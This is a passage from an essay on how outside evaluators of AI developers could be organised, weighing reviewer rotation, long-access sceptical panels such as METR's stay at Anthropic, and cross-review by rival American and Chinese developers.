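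Rotating reviewers, as Koivula and Tlaie propose, limits how close an evaluator can grow to one company, but it also wastes the knowledge the evaluator has built up. If an evaluator needs six months to learn a developer's systems, a two-year term leaves three-quarters of the time for informed work, compared with nine-tenths for a five-year term. Rotation is also not enough by itself. Gujarat's three-year limit did not stop auditors from filing false reports, because the plant also chose the next auditor.

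A third option is to give sceptical outsiders full access and enough time to learn. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic came fairly close, and its team changed its mind about how fast research was accelerating. That suggests access can overcome both ignorance and an initial opinion. But METR's staff are specialists, and some have worked for developers. A panel of statisticians, accident investigators and engineers from other industries would share fewer of the field's assumptions, but would need longer. Its members should doubt the company's evidence but not have decided on the answer in advance, as the members of Team B had.

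Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers could review one another's models. Competitors have knowledge that most outsiders lack and no reason to be lenient, but they would gain from failing a good model and from seeing how it works. They would therefore make poor judges, but they could suggest useful tests to an independent team, which would run them and interpret the results.
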